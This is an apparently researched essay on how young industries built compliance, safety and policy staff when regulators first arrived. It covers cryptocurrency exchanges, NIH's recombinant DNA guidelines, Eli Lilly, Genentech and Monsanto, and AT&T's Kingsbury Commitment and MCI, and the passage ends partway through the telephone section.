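# How young industries build compliance capacity when regulators first arrive

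## What compliance capacity is and how regulators first reached four industries

Governments usually start regulating an industry after its first firms are already trading. By then the firms have founders, engineers and salespeople, but often nobody whose job is to deal with rules. They lack compliance capacity, which is the people, authority, procedures and records that let a firm know its legal duties, meet them and show that it has met them. American telephone companies, biotechnology firms, social media companies and cryptocurrency exchanges all went through a first encounter with a regulator. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, are going through theirs now.

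Compliance capacity includes authority and records as well as the more visible people and procedures. Without the authority to stop a sale, a compliance officer can't prevent the firm from breaking the rule. Records matter because a regulator who arrives two years later has little else to go on.

In *Corporate Governance in an Era of Compliance*, Griffith (2016) describes the compliance function, an idea related to compliance capacity, as the means by which firms adapt their behaviour to law, regulation and social norms. He traces it to prosecutors and regulators, who press companies to adopt it when settling cases, rather than to shareholders or boards. He was writing about large companies, some of which were hiring hundreds of compliance officers. A young firm can come under the same pressure without having a compliance department.

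Compliance is also a recent occupation. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, in *The Emergence of Compliance*, dates the field from the early 1990s, when new federal sentencing guidelines offered lighter punishment to companies that policed themselves. A telephone company in 1910 or a biotechnology firm in 1976 could not have hired a trained compliance officer. Lawyers, engineers and scientists did whatever compliance work was done. By 2013 a cryptocurrency start-up could recruit from older internet firms. Coinbase's first chief compliance officer, Martine Niejadlik, had held senior posts at eBay, PayPal and Amazon. Even so, she told CoinDesk, in *Ex-Coinbase Compliance Exec*, that she "thought he was nuts" when the chief executive first called her about bitcoin.

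### Compliance, safety and policy staff

A bitcoin exchange with thirty employees might get a letter from the Treasury asking why it has never reported a suspicious customer. Its compliance staff would answer. Their job is to see that the firm follows rules made by others, so they know which reports the law requires and can pull the transactions to check. An engineer who tries to steal coins from the exchange's own wallets, to find the weakness before a thief does, is safety staff, because the work reduces the harm the product can do whether or not any rule requires it. An employee who tries to persuade a state legislator that a proposed fee would close small exchanges is policy staff, whose job is to deal with lawmakers and regulators and try to influence the rules. A firm can be strong in one of these jobs and have nobody in the others, so a firm with a good lobbyist may still have nobody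 to file its reports.

In very small firms one person may hold several of the jobs at once. At BitInstant, a New York exchange that closed in July 2013, chief executive Charlie Shrem was also the compliance officer and the vice chairman of a foundation that promoted bitcoin. The firm had registered with the Treasury and had anti-money-laundering restrictions. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Bitcoin Exchangers*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that Shrem helped a lucrative customer get around those restrictions, knowing that the customer was reselling bitcoin to drug buyers on the Silk Road website, and never filed a report on the trades. Shrem was sentenced to two years in prison, according to the same office's *Former CEO of Bitcoin Exchange Company Sentenced in Manhattan Federal Court* (2014). BitInstant had a compliance officer,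 a registration and a set of procedures, but nobody with both the authority and the motive to turn down the revenue.

### Why the first regulator depends on the firms

Regulators also arrive without all the information they need. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) lists what an agency must learn before it can write a sensible rule: whether a harm exists and how large it is, what causes it, what firms could do differently, and what each option would cost or damage. General science answers some of this, and an agency can study how a pollutant affects health about as well as a company can. But it cannot easily find out how a given plant could emit less or how long a redesign would take, because the firm owns the process and learns these things in the ordinary course of business.

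Their best example is tobacco. David Kessler, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had agency chemists test whether manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes. The chemists repeated their tests hundreds of times, then spent weeks looking for mica particles that might have been a source of the added nicotine, but found nothing useful. Kessler got far better evidence from inside the industry.

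Legal force has limits. An agency can demand documents only where Congress has given it that power, which the FDA largely lacked in the tobacco case. A determined firm can contest a demand for a long time. The agency also has to know what to ask for, and a firm under hostile questioning tends to answer only what it is asked.

Coglianese and colleagues model disclosure as a game between two companies that know about the same hazard. Both do best if neither tells the regulator, since disclosure invites stricter rules for the whole sector and cannot be undone. If either expects the other to talk, it should talk too. Similar firms stay silent, but silence breaks down when firms differ, because a company that can control the hazard cheaply may gain from a rule that costs its rival more. On this account, the regulator's strategy is to find or create such differences. The article even defends some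 closeness between an agency and a single firm, if the firm gives up useful information in return.

The model assumes that firms know the relevant facts, which is only partly true in a young industry. A company with no safety staff may never have run the tests, and it has some reason not to, since knowing about a fix brings pressure to adopt it. Firms probably also differ widely at this stage, so one forthcoming company can supply a good part of what the first regulator believes.

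Voluntary sharing has a mixed record. CSIS, in *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, cites a US government programme for exchanging intelligence on cyberattacks, which many companies joined but in which few shared anything useful. Sharing has worked better in aviation, where airlines and manufacturers send incident reports to Mitre, a federally funded research organisation. The reports circulate without names, which removes much of the fear of punishment. Too much information can also be a problem. Wagner argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure* that parties can come to dominate an agency's decisions by flooding it with information they are not required to filter.

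Agencies are often short of people to judge what they receive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, became the main federal privacy regulator for social media. Eight years after its order against Facebook, the FTC (2020) had 40 to 45 employees in its privacy division. Britain's data protection office, in a country with about a fifth of the population, had about 700, though the FTC pointed out that the British office also supervises public bodies. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), one member said the whole FTC had five technologists. Writing rules also takes many staff hours. One credit-reporting statute led to more than ten FTC rules, which took the agency over 50,000 hours in three years.

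The third gap is legal. Coglianese, writing alone about new technology, notes that some of its problems fall under several agencies and some may fall under none. Bitcoin clearly fell under several. Niejadlik complained that the tax authority treated it as property while the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, labelled it a currency. In fact, FinCEN (2013) held in guidance of 18 March 2013 that virtual currency was not "currency" under its regulations, since no country had made it legal tender. But those regulations define money transmission to include sending any "value that substitutes for currency", so FinCEN considered a business that exchanged bitcoin for dollars to be a money transmitter, though not a person who bought groceries with it. The derivatives regulator had not decided whether bitcoin was a commodity, and its officials told Congress's audit office,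 GAO, in 2014 that they would wait until the market forced them to decide.

### The forms that first rules take

First rules are the first binding or officially endorsed requirements written for an industry's new activity. They took different legal forms in the four industries, and the form largely determines how soon a firm needs staff.

Regulation of biotechnology began with guidelines for work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued them on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) applied them that day to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and expected other laboratories to adopt them. It had already briefed industry representatives, and it set up an office to run the scheme. The first version bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service,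 1982), so a company splicing genes with its own money could comply voluntarily or ignore the guidelines without breaking the law.

A statute binds every firm it covers at once. In 1910 the Mann-Elkins Act put interstate telephone service under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which until then had mainly regulated railways. An agency can also interpret an old statute to cover a new industry, as happened when the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, was applied to bitcoin exchanges. The exchanges had to register, assess their exposure to money laundering, write a programme to reduce it, keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more, and report suspicious activity. A firm that had never thought of itself as a financial business could acquire all these duties in a single day.

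Where a licence is required, a firm has to satisfy the regulator before it may trade. American states license money transmitters, and New York added a special licence for virtual currency businesses, the BitLicense, in 2015. Trading without the required licence can be a crime, and Shrem faced a charge for it that carried up to five years in prison. Niejadlik listed the cost of licensing among the particular burdens on bitcoin companies, along with repeatedly having to obtain surety bonds and audited accounts from insurers and accountants who were wary of the business.

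A consent order binds one firm, often for many years, and the firm accepts it to settle a regulator's case. The FTC has relied on consent orders because, for most unfair or deceptive practices, it cannot fine a company for a first violation but can seek penalties if the company breaks an order. Facebook came under an order in 2012, and in 2019 the FTC and the Justice Department announced a $5 billion penalty for alleged violations of it, including a failure to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. FTC orders commonly require such a programme, with an independent expert to assess it every two years.

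The money-laundering rules and the FTC's privacy orders both leave many of the particular measures to the firm, but require it to study its own risks, write a plan and keep to it. Coglianese calls this management-based regulation and expects regulators of new technology to want it often, because it suits problems that an agency cannot yet define or measure. The firm has to do the analysis instead, and it needs compliance staff for that, which explains much of the later hiring.

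| Industry | First federal rules | Body and form | Staff the firms had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephony | 1910 | Interstate Commerce Commission, by statute | At the dominant Bell companies, the lawyers, accountants and engineers of a large corporation |
| Biotechnology | 1976 | NIH, by guidelines binding only on research it supported | Founders and scientists at the start-ups; staff used to drug regulation at established drug makers |
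| Social media | 2012 (Facebook's order) | FTC, by consent order | In-house lawyers and policy staff at Facebook |
| Cryptocurrency | 2013 | FinCEN, by guidance on an existing statute | A chief executive doubling as compliance officer at BitInstant; a first chief compliance officer at Coinbase |

The last column is the least certain. Start-ups, unlike agencies, rarely publish their head counts, and some of the best detail on small exchanges comes from prosecutions, which pick out the worst of them. The column still suggests that the description of a young firm with no relevant staff fits the biotechnology and cryptocurrency start-ups much better than it fits Bell or Facebook. Bell and Facebook had plenty of lawyers but lacked a settled way of meeting newly created duties.

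### What four cases can answer

These histories raise two questions. The first is how firms without compliance or policy staff influenced the first rules. The second is when the staff they then hired changed what the firms did, rather than producing symbolic compliance, meaning offices and reports that change little.

The four industries suit these questions because in each one the firms understood the activity better than the regulator did when it arrived. Together they also cover a century and the main forms of first rules. Other choices are reasonable, and *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) uses commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. Nuclear power is left out because the American government developed the technology itself, so its regulators were already familiar with it. It would otherwise be a strong candidate, since its operators built a respected body to police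 themselves after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

Most of the cases are American, which matters most for the second question. American agencies impose much of their compliance policy through settlements with individual firms. In a country that legislates for a whole sector first, companies would have different reasons to hire compliance staff and would probably do so at a different time.

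All four industries also survived, though some of their firms did not. The exchange Mt. Gox filed for bankruptcy in February 2014 after a security breach in which, according to GAO's *The Risks of Virtual Currencies* (2014), it lost bitcoins worth more than $460 million. But the sample includes no industry that was destroyed by its first rules or that collapsed in scandal before a regulator reached it, so it probably makes early regulation look easier to survive than it is. It also cannot show whether compliance capacity helped an industry survive, because there is no failed industry for comparison.

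## Choosing whether to ask for rules, volunteer or wait, as biotechnology firms did

Before hiring any compliance staff, a young firm that expects regulation has to choose whether to ask the government for rules, voluntarily follow official rules that don't legally bind it, or keep working and wait. Biotechnology companies did all of these between 1975 and 2001. Most of the companies that spliced genes in the 1970s volunteered. Monsanto, a chemical company moving into genetically modified crops, asked for regulation in the 1980s and for much less of it in the 1990s. Waiting is the hardest choice to document because it leaves little written record, but Genentech's early years come close to an example.

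### How scientists wrote the first rules

Researchers who used gene splicing were the first to call for rules on it. In 1973, scientists at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of specialist research meetings, voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences whether the technique could accidentally create a dangerous organism. According to Judith Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), the Academy's panel then asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, asked NIH to form an advisory committee to devise guidelines, and called for an international conference.

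About 150 scientists attended that conference, held at Asilomar on the California coast in February 1975. They replaced the pause with a scheme in which the precautions for an experiment rose with its estimated risk, and they agreed not to do some experiments. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee developed the scheme into the guidelines of June 1976, which at first bound only NIH-funded researchers.

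The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, where researchers handled everything inside sealed cabinets. Biological containment meant splicing genes into organisms too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* kept in laboratories since 1922. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, bred a version of K-12 that bile, sunlight or detergent would harm, and described it in the House Committee on Science and Technology's hearings, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

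NIH gave much of the work of checking researchers' precautions to a committee at each institution, now called an institutional biosafety committee. A researcher describes the planned experiment to the committee, which compares it with the guidelines and judges whether the containment is adequate. The committee must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, according to NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009). The committee had authority at a university because breaking the rules could mean losing a grant, a threat NIH could not use against a private company. A start-up that volunteered would still need such a committee, which would probably be its first safety body.

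Companies had little part in the decisions at Asilomar. Irving Johnson, research vice president at the drug maker Eli Lilly, complained in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983) that the meeting had too few people from industry or with experience of infectious disease. One result was a limit of 10 litres on any culture of spliced bacteria. The scientists picked that figure because it was about the most that ordinary laboratory centrifuges could conveniently handle. Nobody suggested that a larger volume of a safe organism was more dangerous. Few of the scientists imagined anyone growing these bacteria on a large scale, so they set a limit that ruled out manufacturing, though it did not hinder university research.

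### Why companies volunteered

Rebecca Rawls (1977) estimated in *Chemical & Engineering News* that probably fewer than a dozen American companies were splicing genes, or about to start, in July 1977. Every company Rawls contacted claimed to follow the NIH guidelines voluntarily.

Meeting the guidelines was fairly cheap for established drug makers. Upjohn already had laboratories for infectious organisms that more than met the P2 standard, and its gene splicing so far needed only P1. Abbott had full-time biohazard officers and medical monitoring for its staff. Ronald Wiegand, who directed antibiotics research at Abbott, told Rawls that meeting the guidelines was not difficult, but that proving it took time and money "because you have to have written records". He thought drug companies had an advantage over universities because the FDA had long required them to show compliance.

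Cetus, a small company in Berkeley, had less to draw on. It had done no gene splicing when its president, Ronald Cape, promised Congress in March 1977 that it would follow the guidelines, but it was getting ready. Its staff had taken a laboratory safety course at Stanford, and Cape had sent the federal workplace-safety institute detailed comments on medical checks and record keeping for gene-splicing staff. He also asked to see any rules for industrial laboratories while they were still in draft. This was policy work as much as safety work, and Cape, who had a doctorate in molecular biology, did it through personal letters.

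Companies were much less willing to let outsiders onto their safety committees, as some bills then before Congress would have required. Irving Johnson told Rawls that showing research plans to outsiders might endanger patents. Companies preferred committees made up of their own employees, some perhaps from unrelated departments such as personnel, and Lilly and many others already had one. Cape told the House committee that some experts thought complying with the guidelines counted as publishing an invention, which would make it unpatentable. In 2001 Chassy, Abramson and colleagues noted in *Evaluation of the U.S. Regulatory Process for Crops Developed Through Biotechnology* that industry generally still followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, but might have its own standards for including members of the public and releasing minutes.

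William Young, who ran Lilly's early insulin development, doubted that compliance was really voluntary. Young (2006), in *Director of Manufacturing at Genentech*, recalled that Lilly wanted to be seen as one of the "good guys", but also that the FDA intended to look for compliance when a company applied to sell a drug. So a drug maker that ignored the guidelines in 1977 risked trouble when it applied some years later. A company whose products needed no approval would have had much less reason to volunteer.

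*Regulators almost killed biotech before it began* (Klee, 2025) argues instead that Genentech came out ahead because it stayed out of the rules' reach. A venture capitalist and the gene-splicing pioneer Herbert Boyer founded the company in 1976. In this account, which draws on Sally Smith Hughes's history of the company, Genentech paid for its own experiments, so the restrictions that slowed universities mostly did not apply to it. A 1977 project partly supports this. Genentech paid for work in Boyer's department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where researchers got bacteria to make somatostatin, a small human hormone. Nobody sent NIH the usual notice, because the money was private, and the university's own review committee had not received its form either.

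Klee also argues that the rules scared large companies away from human insulin, but this is hard to reconcile with Rawls's reporting that Lilly already had gene-splicing laboratories and had named insulin as a possible product. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995), Genentech beat teams at Harvard and UCSF to synthetic insulin because universities and companies had different incentives and focus. Despite its freedom, Genentech could not bring insulin to market alone. By Young's account, it had about fifty people and no real manufacturing, so it supplied the bacteria and Lilly did the development. Genentech could wait partly because Lilly was volunteering.

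### The uncertified plasmid

The breach that most damaged trust in the guidelines happened in a university laboratory, where the guidelines were binding. Early in 1977, researchers at UCSF cloned the insulin gene with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries a spliced gene into a bacterium. NIH had to certify such plasmids before use and had not certified this one. The researchers destroyed the clones and started again with another plasmid, but did not tell the university's review committee for months. An NIH official had taken a telephone call about a plasmid in March and forgotten about the call. The agency learned what had happened from a reporter at the journal *Science*.

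In November a Senate subcommittee under Adlai Stevenson III questioned the researchers step by step about their actions. Stevenson told them that if regulation followed, they would have brought it on their whole profession. The subcommittee also pressed NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, on why the agency had known so little. Fredrickson had always refused to make NIH a regulatory agency, and its office for the guidelines consisted of a director and one assistant. He concluded privately that the guidelines needed to be tougher. He also thought NIH would have to give up on self-regulation unless a mild federal law overriding state and local rules passed within about six months.

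No such law was passed. The episode is still a useful caution, because neither a binding rule nor a local committee had led to a prompt report. The researchers knew, one NIH official partly knew, and nobody was responsible for connecting the two.

### Did volunteering prevent a statute?

Congress had been working on a law for most of that year. Its bills ranged from a complete moratorium to licences for laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy's S. 1217, which would have created a national commission to regulate the work, cleared its committee in July 1977. H.R. 11192 cleared the House committees in March and April 1978. Neither bill reached the floor. A much milder bill in 1980, S. 2234, would have required private laboratories only to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it.

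The main gap in the guidelines was private research. Maxine Singer, one of the scientists who had first raised the alarm, told the House committee that there was an "urgent need" to close it. Companies may have weakened the case for a statute by complying voluntarily, since a statute would add less if every company already followed the guidelines.

In September 1976, the president of the drug makers' trade association promised a Senate subcommittee that its members intended to follow the guidelines. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits knew about this promise and still went on drafting legislation. They mentioned the promise in a letter to companies the following February, in which they also endorsed extending the guidelines to the private sector and raised the possibility of legislation. S. 1217 cleared committee five months later.

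Some of the volunteers wanted Congress to act. Cape told the House committee that compliance should be a matter for legislation. David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained why many scientists would accept a federal law even though they feared it. Cities and states, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, had started to write their own rules, and Baltimore called the resulting patchwork "an intolerable situation" for research.

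New evidence about risk is a better explanation, though also incomplete. In June 1977 NIH's advisory committee reviewed experiments in which researchers had failed to turn K-12 into a dangerous germ, even by giving it the genes for known toxins. Other experiments showed that foreign DNA usually made bacteria less fit. The committee concluded that everything it had learned tended to lower its estimate of the risk from work with K-12. The evidence came at about the right time to weaken the Senate bill, which stalled that October. But the House committees approved H.R. 11192 the following spring, after they had had the evidence for most of a year.

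Scientists were also lobbying. At the 1977 Gordon Conference, 137 of the 160 participants signed an open letter to Congress warning that unwieldy regulation would hold back the field. The letter carried unusual weight because the same annual meeting had started the regulatory process four years earlier. Universities lobbied too. That August, Willard Fornell, the patent administrator at the University of Minnesota, wrote to an NIH lawyer asking for news of the bills, "so that we can do our lobbying bit where it is needed". Fornell (1977) did not object to regulation itself, but the university wanted the health department to do it because it expected a science-oriented agency to protect its commercial secrets better than Kennedy's commission would.

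The effects of evidence and lobbying are hard to separate because the scientists used the evidence to lobby. Together they probably did more to stop the bills than the companies' promises did. Volunteering seems to have played a smaller part by making it easier for Congress to do nothing. If Lilly or Upjohn had openly refused to comply, supporters of S. 1217 could have cited the refusal as an example of the gap they wanted to close. Paul Rogers, a former congressman from Florida, later said of the outcome that "there wasn't a necessity to pass a law". Irving Johnson quotes the remark with approval, which is unsurprising because he was an executive at a company that had testified in both houses.

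### How Lilly got the limit lifted

With no statute in place, the guidelines could change quickly, once NIH had given itself a way to change them. The 1976 version had none. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who later served on the advisory committee, considers this a bigger fault than the strictness of the original rules, and writes in the foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson that a proposal to revise them could look like a violation. The revision of December 1978 set up a procedure, with public notice, an open meeting of the advisory committee and a final decision by the director. The main changes that followed, as Judith Johnson lists them, were these:

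| Date | Change to the guidelines |
|---|---|
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments; many researchers need notify only their local committee, not NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower containment again, and simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12, after representatives of the local committees wrote to ask for changes |
| April 1982 | A general revision, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

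About 80 per cent of all gene-splicing studies used K-12, so the exemption of July 1981 took most of the field outside the rules. Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 call for caution, and a colleague had proposed going further, by turning all the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. The advisory committee discussed their proposal in April 1981, before the exemption, and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory wherever NIH funded the institution. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still says that compliance is mandatory at every institution with NIH funding for such work, and that researchers unsure which category an experiment falls into should register it.

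In June 1979 Lilly became the first company to apply for an exception to the 10-litre limit, and that October it got permission to grow its insulin-making bacteria in 150-litre vessels. In 1980 NIH raised Lilly's limit to 2,000 litres. In its application for that increase, Lilly supplied engineering specifications, monitoring systems and operating procedures, and NIH officials and members of the advisory committee visited the plant. Young's team had built a laboratory fermenter that ran below atmospheric pressure, so that any leak would draw air in rather than let bacteria out. By 1983 the company was routinely using 10,000-gallon fermenters.

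NIH needed the company's engineering data to judge these requests. In 1980 it also published draft recommendations for large-scale work, which other companies used as a model for their applications. Genentech was among the firms that submitted proposals voluntarily, and the advisory committee had to decide whether to hold closed sessions to protect trade secrets. Walters describes the committee's role towards industry as "quasi-regulatory". Fredrickson encouraged the committee to continue until the FDA and other agencies had their own expertise, and later thought it had helped to prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory.

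Volunteering also trained people. Young, an engineer, had gone before the advisory committee for Lilly, and in 1980 the start-up Genentech hired him to work on manufacturing. He was one of the few people who had designed a contained system, documented it and defended it before an official body.

Accounts differ on how much damage the episode did. Klee's title describes regulators as almost killing the industry. Walters thinks Asilomar and the advisory committee together set the research back by two or three years at most. Lilly applied to sell human insulin in May 1982, less than four years after the first laboratory success, and the FDA approved it the same year. That speed fits Walters's estimate better, though it doesn't account for companies that never started.

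### How Monsanto asked for rules and then against them

Crops raised a different problem because a field can't be sealed. In June 1986 the Reagan administration published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the industry's products among existing agencies under existing laws. In practice the Department of Agriculture took charge of field trials, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of plants that make their own pesticide, and the FDA of food. In its announcement, the White House promised industry "a measure of regulatory certainty" (Reagan Library, 1986).

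Monsanto had lobbied for regulation. *Biotechnology Food*, a *New York Times* investigation by Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001), describes how four of its executives visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986 to ask for it. Leonard Guarraia, who was there, remembered that the company had no products yet but "bugged him for regulation". The executives feared that a nervous public would reject modified food unless the government vouched for it. Monsanto's earlier lobbying matters more, because the visit came some months after the framework, which grew out of a proposal of December 1984. When the head of the EPA doubted that his agency should regulate field tests at all, Monsanto's people overcame the objection by raising the prospect of congressional hearings.

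In a strategy draft of October 1986, Monsanto also proposed bringing in its critics, consumer and environmental groups, as regular advisers. Earle Harbison, the company's president, expected persuasion to take at least a decade.

Advanced Genetic Sciences, a smaller company with a bacterium meant to protect plants from frost, did not wait for regulators. The EPA penalised it for testing the bacterium outdoors without approval. In 1987 the company got approval, and staff sprayed strawberry and potato plants in two Californian towns. The agency's rules required them to wear protective suits and respirators, and the photographs alarmed people around the world even though the EPA had approved the test.

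In the early 1990s Robert Shapiro, who had taken over Monsanto's agricultural division, dropped the slow consultation, and the company now wanted its crops on the market quickly. In May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced a policy that let companies sell most genetically modified foods without FDA approval, made them responsible for testing, and did not require labels. Some FDA scientists had objected in writing. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, complained that the industry had no data for its claim that genetic modification had no unintended effects. The head of the agency's veterinary centre wanted tests and a government review of every such food before sale.

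Opponents built a campaign on the policy. Jeremy Rifkin, the best known of them, told the *Times* reporters that mandatory tests and labels would have made it "more difficult for us to mobilize the opposition". Protesters tore up fields in Europe, and American exports of the foods slowed to a stop. Then, in 2000, a modified corn called StarLink turned up in taco shells. Regulators had judged it unfit for people to eat, and the industry had to make a sweeping recall. Frito-Lay and Gerber announced that they would avoid some modified ingredients. Monsanto, its share price depressed, merged into the drug company Pharmacia.

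Eichenwald and colleagues make the 1992 policy's role in this seem clearer than it is. Their main witnesses, Harbison and the former strategy chief Will Carpenter, had designed the approach that Shapiro abandoned, and Shapiro declined to comment. European farmers distrusted the crops while Harbison was still in charge, and the company's worst early blunder, a hormone to raise milk yields, also dates from the consulting years. StarLink came from a different company, Aventis. Because the plant made its own pesticide, it fell under binding EPA rules, which allowed it only in animal feed. The recall is therefore better evidence of poor grain separation than of light food regulation. Meanwhile, Chassy and colleagues report that American farmers planted more than 75 million acres of modified crops in 2000, up from about 4 million in 1996.

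Still, the policy did the industry harm that it could easily have avoided, because companies got little public credit for going through a voluntary review. They submitted their safety data to the FDA, and 49 modified plants had been through the review by early 2001. They were already doing nearly everything that a mandatory system would have required. When the FDA proposed in January 2001 to make the submissions compulsory, even supporters expected little practical change. Roger Salquist, whose company Calgene sold the first modified tomato, was surprised that the industry had ever fought labels.

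### What speaks for each choice

Asking for rules makes most sense when a firm stands to lose more from public distrust than from regulation and has no products on the market yet to defend. The firm also needs access to officials. Monsanto could get a meeting with the vice president, which most start-ups could not, though a trade association can provide some of that access. An early sign of failure is that the agency's own experts object to the rules the firm likes, because outsiders will find their memos. Another is that new managers treat the rules as an obstacle and forget why the company wanted them. Henry Miller, who handled biotechnology at the FDA until 1994, thought that agencies had done "exactly what big agribusiness has asked them to do". Whether that amounts to regulatory capture depends on what the public lost as well as on who asked, but suspicion of capture was enough to deprive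 Monsanto of much of what it had hoped to gain.

Volunteering to comply, which frontier AI companies also tried first, worked for Lilly under particular conditions. NIH had already written detailed guidelines, so everyone knew what compliance meant, and the FDA would check later. Lilly also wanted an exception to NIH's volume limit, and a record of good conduct helped it get one. Without those conditions, a promise to comply is worth much less to both the firm and the public. The signs of trouble are mostly small and administrative, such as a form that nobody filed because the money was private, or a regulator who hears about a breach from a journalist. Keeping outsiders off the safety committee may be reasonable to protect secrets, but it leaves the company with nobody independent to vouch for it. If legislators acknowledge the industry's promise but keep drafting legislation, as Kennedy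 and Javits did, the promise has not answered their concern.

Waiting can be a reasonable choice. A company that began work with K-12 in late 1981 avoided most of the rules that Upjohn and Abbott had followed in 1977, and the FDA never issued the gene-splicing regulations it had announced in 1978. Waiting works when the evidence is shifting in the industry's favour and when somebody else is dealing with the regulator, as Lilly did for Genentech. But a firm can rarely know in advance how the evidence will shift, and by waiting it gives up the chance to correct the rules while that is still easy. A penalty like the one at Advanced Genetic Sciences is a late sign that waiting has failed. An earlier sign is a draft rule with a number that nobody who ran a factory would have chosen, such as the 10-litre limit. Lilly did not get the first exception to that limit until late 1979.

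## Settling which regulator and which rules apply, as telephone companies did

Most biotechnology companies at least knew whose guidelines they were deciding about. Vonage, a New Jersey company that sold telephone calls over the internet, did not know which regulator's rules applied to it. In July 2003 Minnesota's commerce department complained to the state's utilities commission that Vonage was operating as a telephone company. If that was right, according to the FCC's *Vonage Holdings Corporation Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2004), Vonage would need the state's permission to operate, and would have to file tariffs (public schedules of prices) and provide and help pay for 911 emergency calling. If Vonage was an internet business instead, it could argue that it owed Minnesota none of this, so it could not yet know which compliance work to start.

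A firm's legal category determines which agency regulates it, which licences it needs and which records it must keep. Its compliance staff can't do much until the firm settles its category, or at least acts on its best guess. Telephone companies have the longest record of disputes over such questions. Cryptocurrency firms have since fought over whether a token is a security, and AI companies over whether Washington or the states should regulate them.

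### AT&T accepts a regulator

AT&T, the parent of the Bell telephone companies, made Theodore Vail its president in 1907. According to the Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?*, the company responded to a surge of competition in those years by buying its rivals. In 1909 it also bought about 30 per cent of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, and Vail became its president as well. Federal officials began to consider an antitrust case.

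According to CircleID (2013), Vail wanted telephony to be a public utility run by AT&T. In annual reports and advertising, he said the company would accept regulation by public commissions. Some states already had such commissions, and from 1910 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) oversaw interstate calls. Regulation by commission suited AT&T, which was buying its competitors, because a utility commission judges whether a monopoly's prices and service are reasonable, while an antitrust court can decide whether the monopoly should exist.

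Commissions also created work that AT&T could do more cheaply than its rivals. A commission needed consistent accounts to judge rates, and AT&T could spread the cost of its accountants over far more telephones than a small-town exchange could. AT&T's publicity staff made the public case for a single regulated system. Together, the accountants and publicity staff did much of what a regulated company needed, though neither group was compliance staff in the modern sense.

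AT&T still refused to let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines, and in 1912 the government sued, according to Cablefax. The company settled on 19 December 1913 in a letter signed by a vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, which became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, AT&T agreed to sell its Western Union stake, to let independent exchanges connect to its long-distance lines, and not to buy competing telephone companies if the ICC objected. In a letter to his attorney general that day, President Woodrow Wilson called it "very gratifying" that the company should "volunteer to adjust the business to the conditions of competition" (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913).

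Competition did not follow, and AT&T eventually held 98 per cent of the long-distance market. Connecting independent exchanges to its lines helped AT&T get there, because an exchange that depended on those lines had little reason to help build a rival network. The limit on buying competitors was also loose. According to the Mackinac Center, AT&T could buy a local system if it sold an equal number of lines elsewhere, which would have let companies trade territory until each had a town to itself. The promise also gave the ICC, which regulated rates, a say over AT&T's purchases. Previously, the company had faced only the Justice Department.

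CircleID and the Mackinac Center both present the deal as Vail's design, which may credit him with too much foresight. AT&T gave up a telegraph company it had owned for only four years, and it did so with a federal suit pending. According to Cablefax, the banker J. P. Morgan, who had put Western Union under Vail's control, was outraged by the suit, and his death in 1913 cleared the way for a settlement. Vail probably had a general aim and took the terms he could get. The deal also did not make the company safe from the government, since the Post Office ran the telephone system for a year from August 1918.

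### MCI asks for a single route

The arrangement lasted about half a century, though in 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over from the ICC. In 1963 Jack Goeken, who sold mobile radios in Illinois, applied to the FCC to build a chain of microwave towers between St Louis and Chicago. He wanted truckers to be able to reach telephone lines through their radios. AT&T and Western Union opposed him.

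According to Hagley's *McGowan at MCI*, AT&T argued that nobody needed the service and that it would force AT&T to raise its rates. The argument about rates had some substance, because AT&T charged the same for calls over similar distances whatever they cost to carry, and revenue from busy routes between cities subsidised quiet rural ones. A newcomer that served only a busy route could undercut AT&T there without bearing any of the rural cost. The FCC therefore had its own reasons to hesitate, and Goeken could not overcome them by showing that his towers worked.

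The delay nearly ruined Microwave Communications Inc., later MCI. After five years Goeken was practically bankrupt, according to Entrepreneur's *William G. McGowan*, and MCI once had trouble borrowing $35,000, according to American Heritage's *The Death of a Monopoly*. In 1968 William McGowan bought half of the company for $50,000, after reading thousands of pages of FCC testimony and hearings. He had concluded that the FCC was moving towards competition and that there was room for the new, narrow category MCI was asking for, a "specialized common carrier" that would offer particular services to the public alongside the general telephone company.

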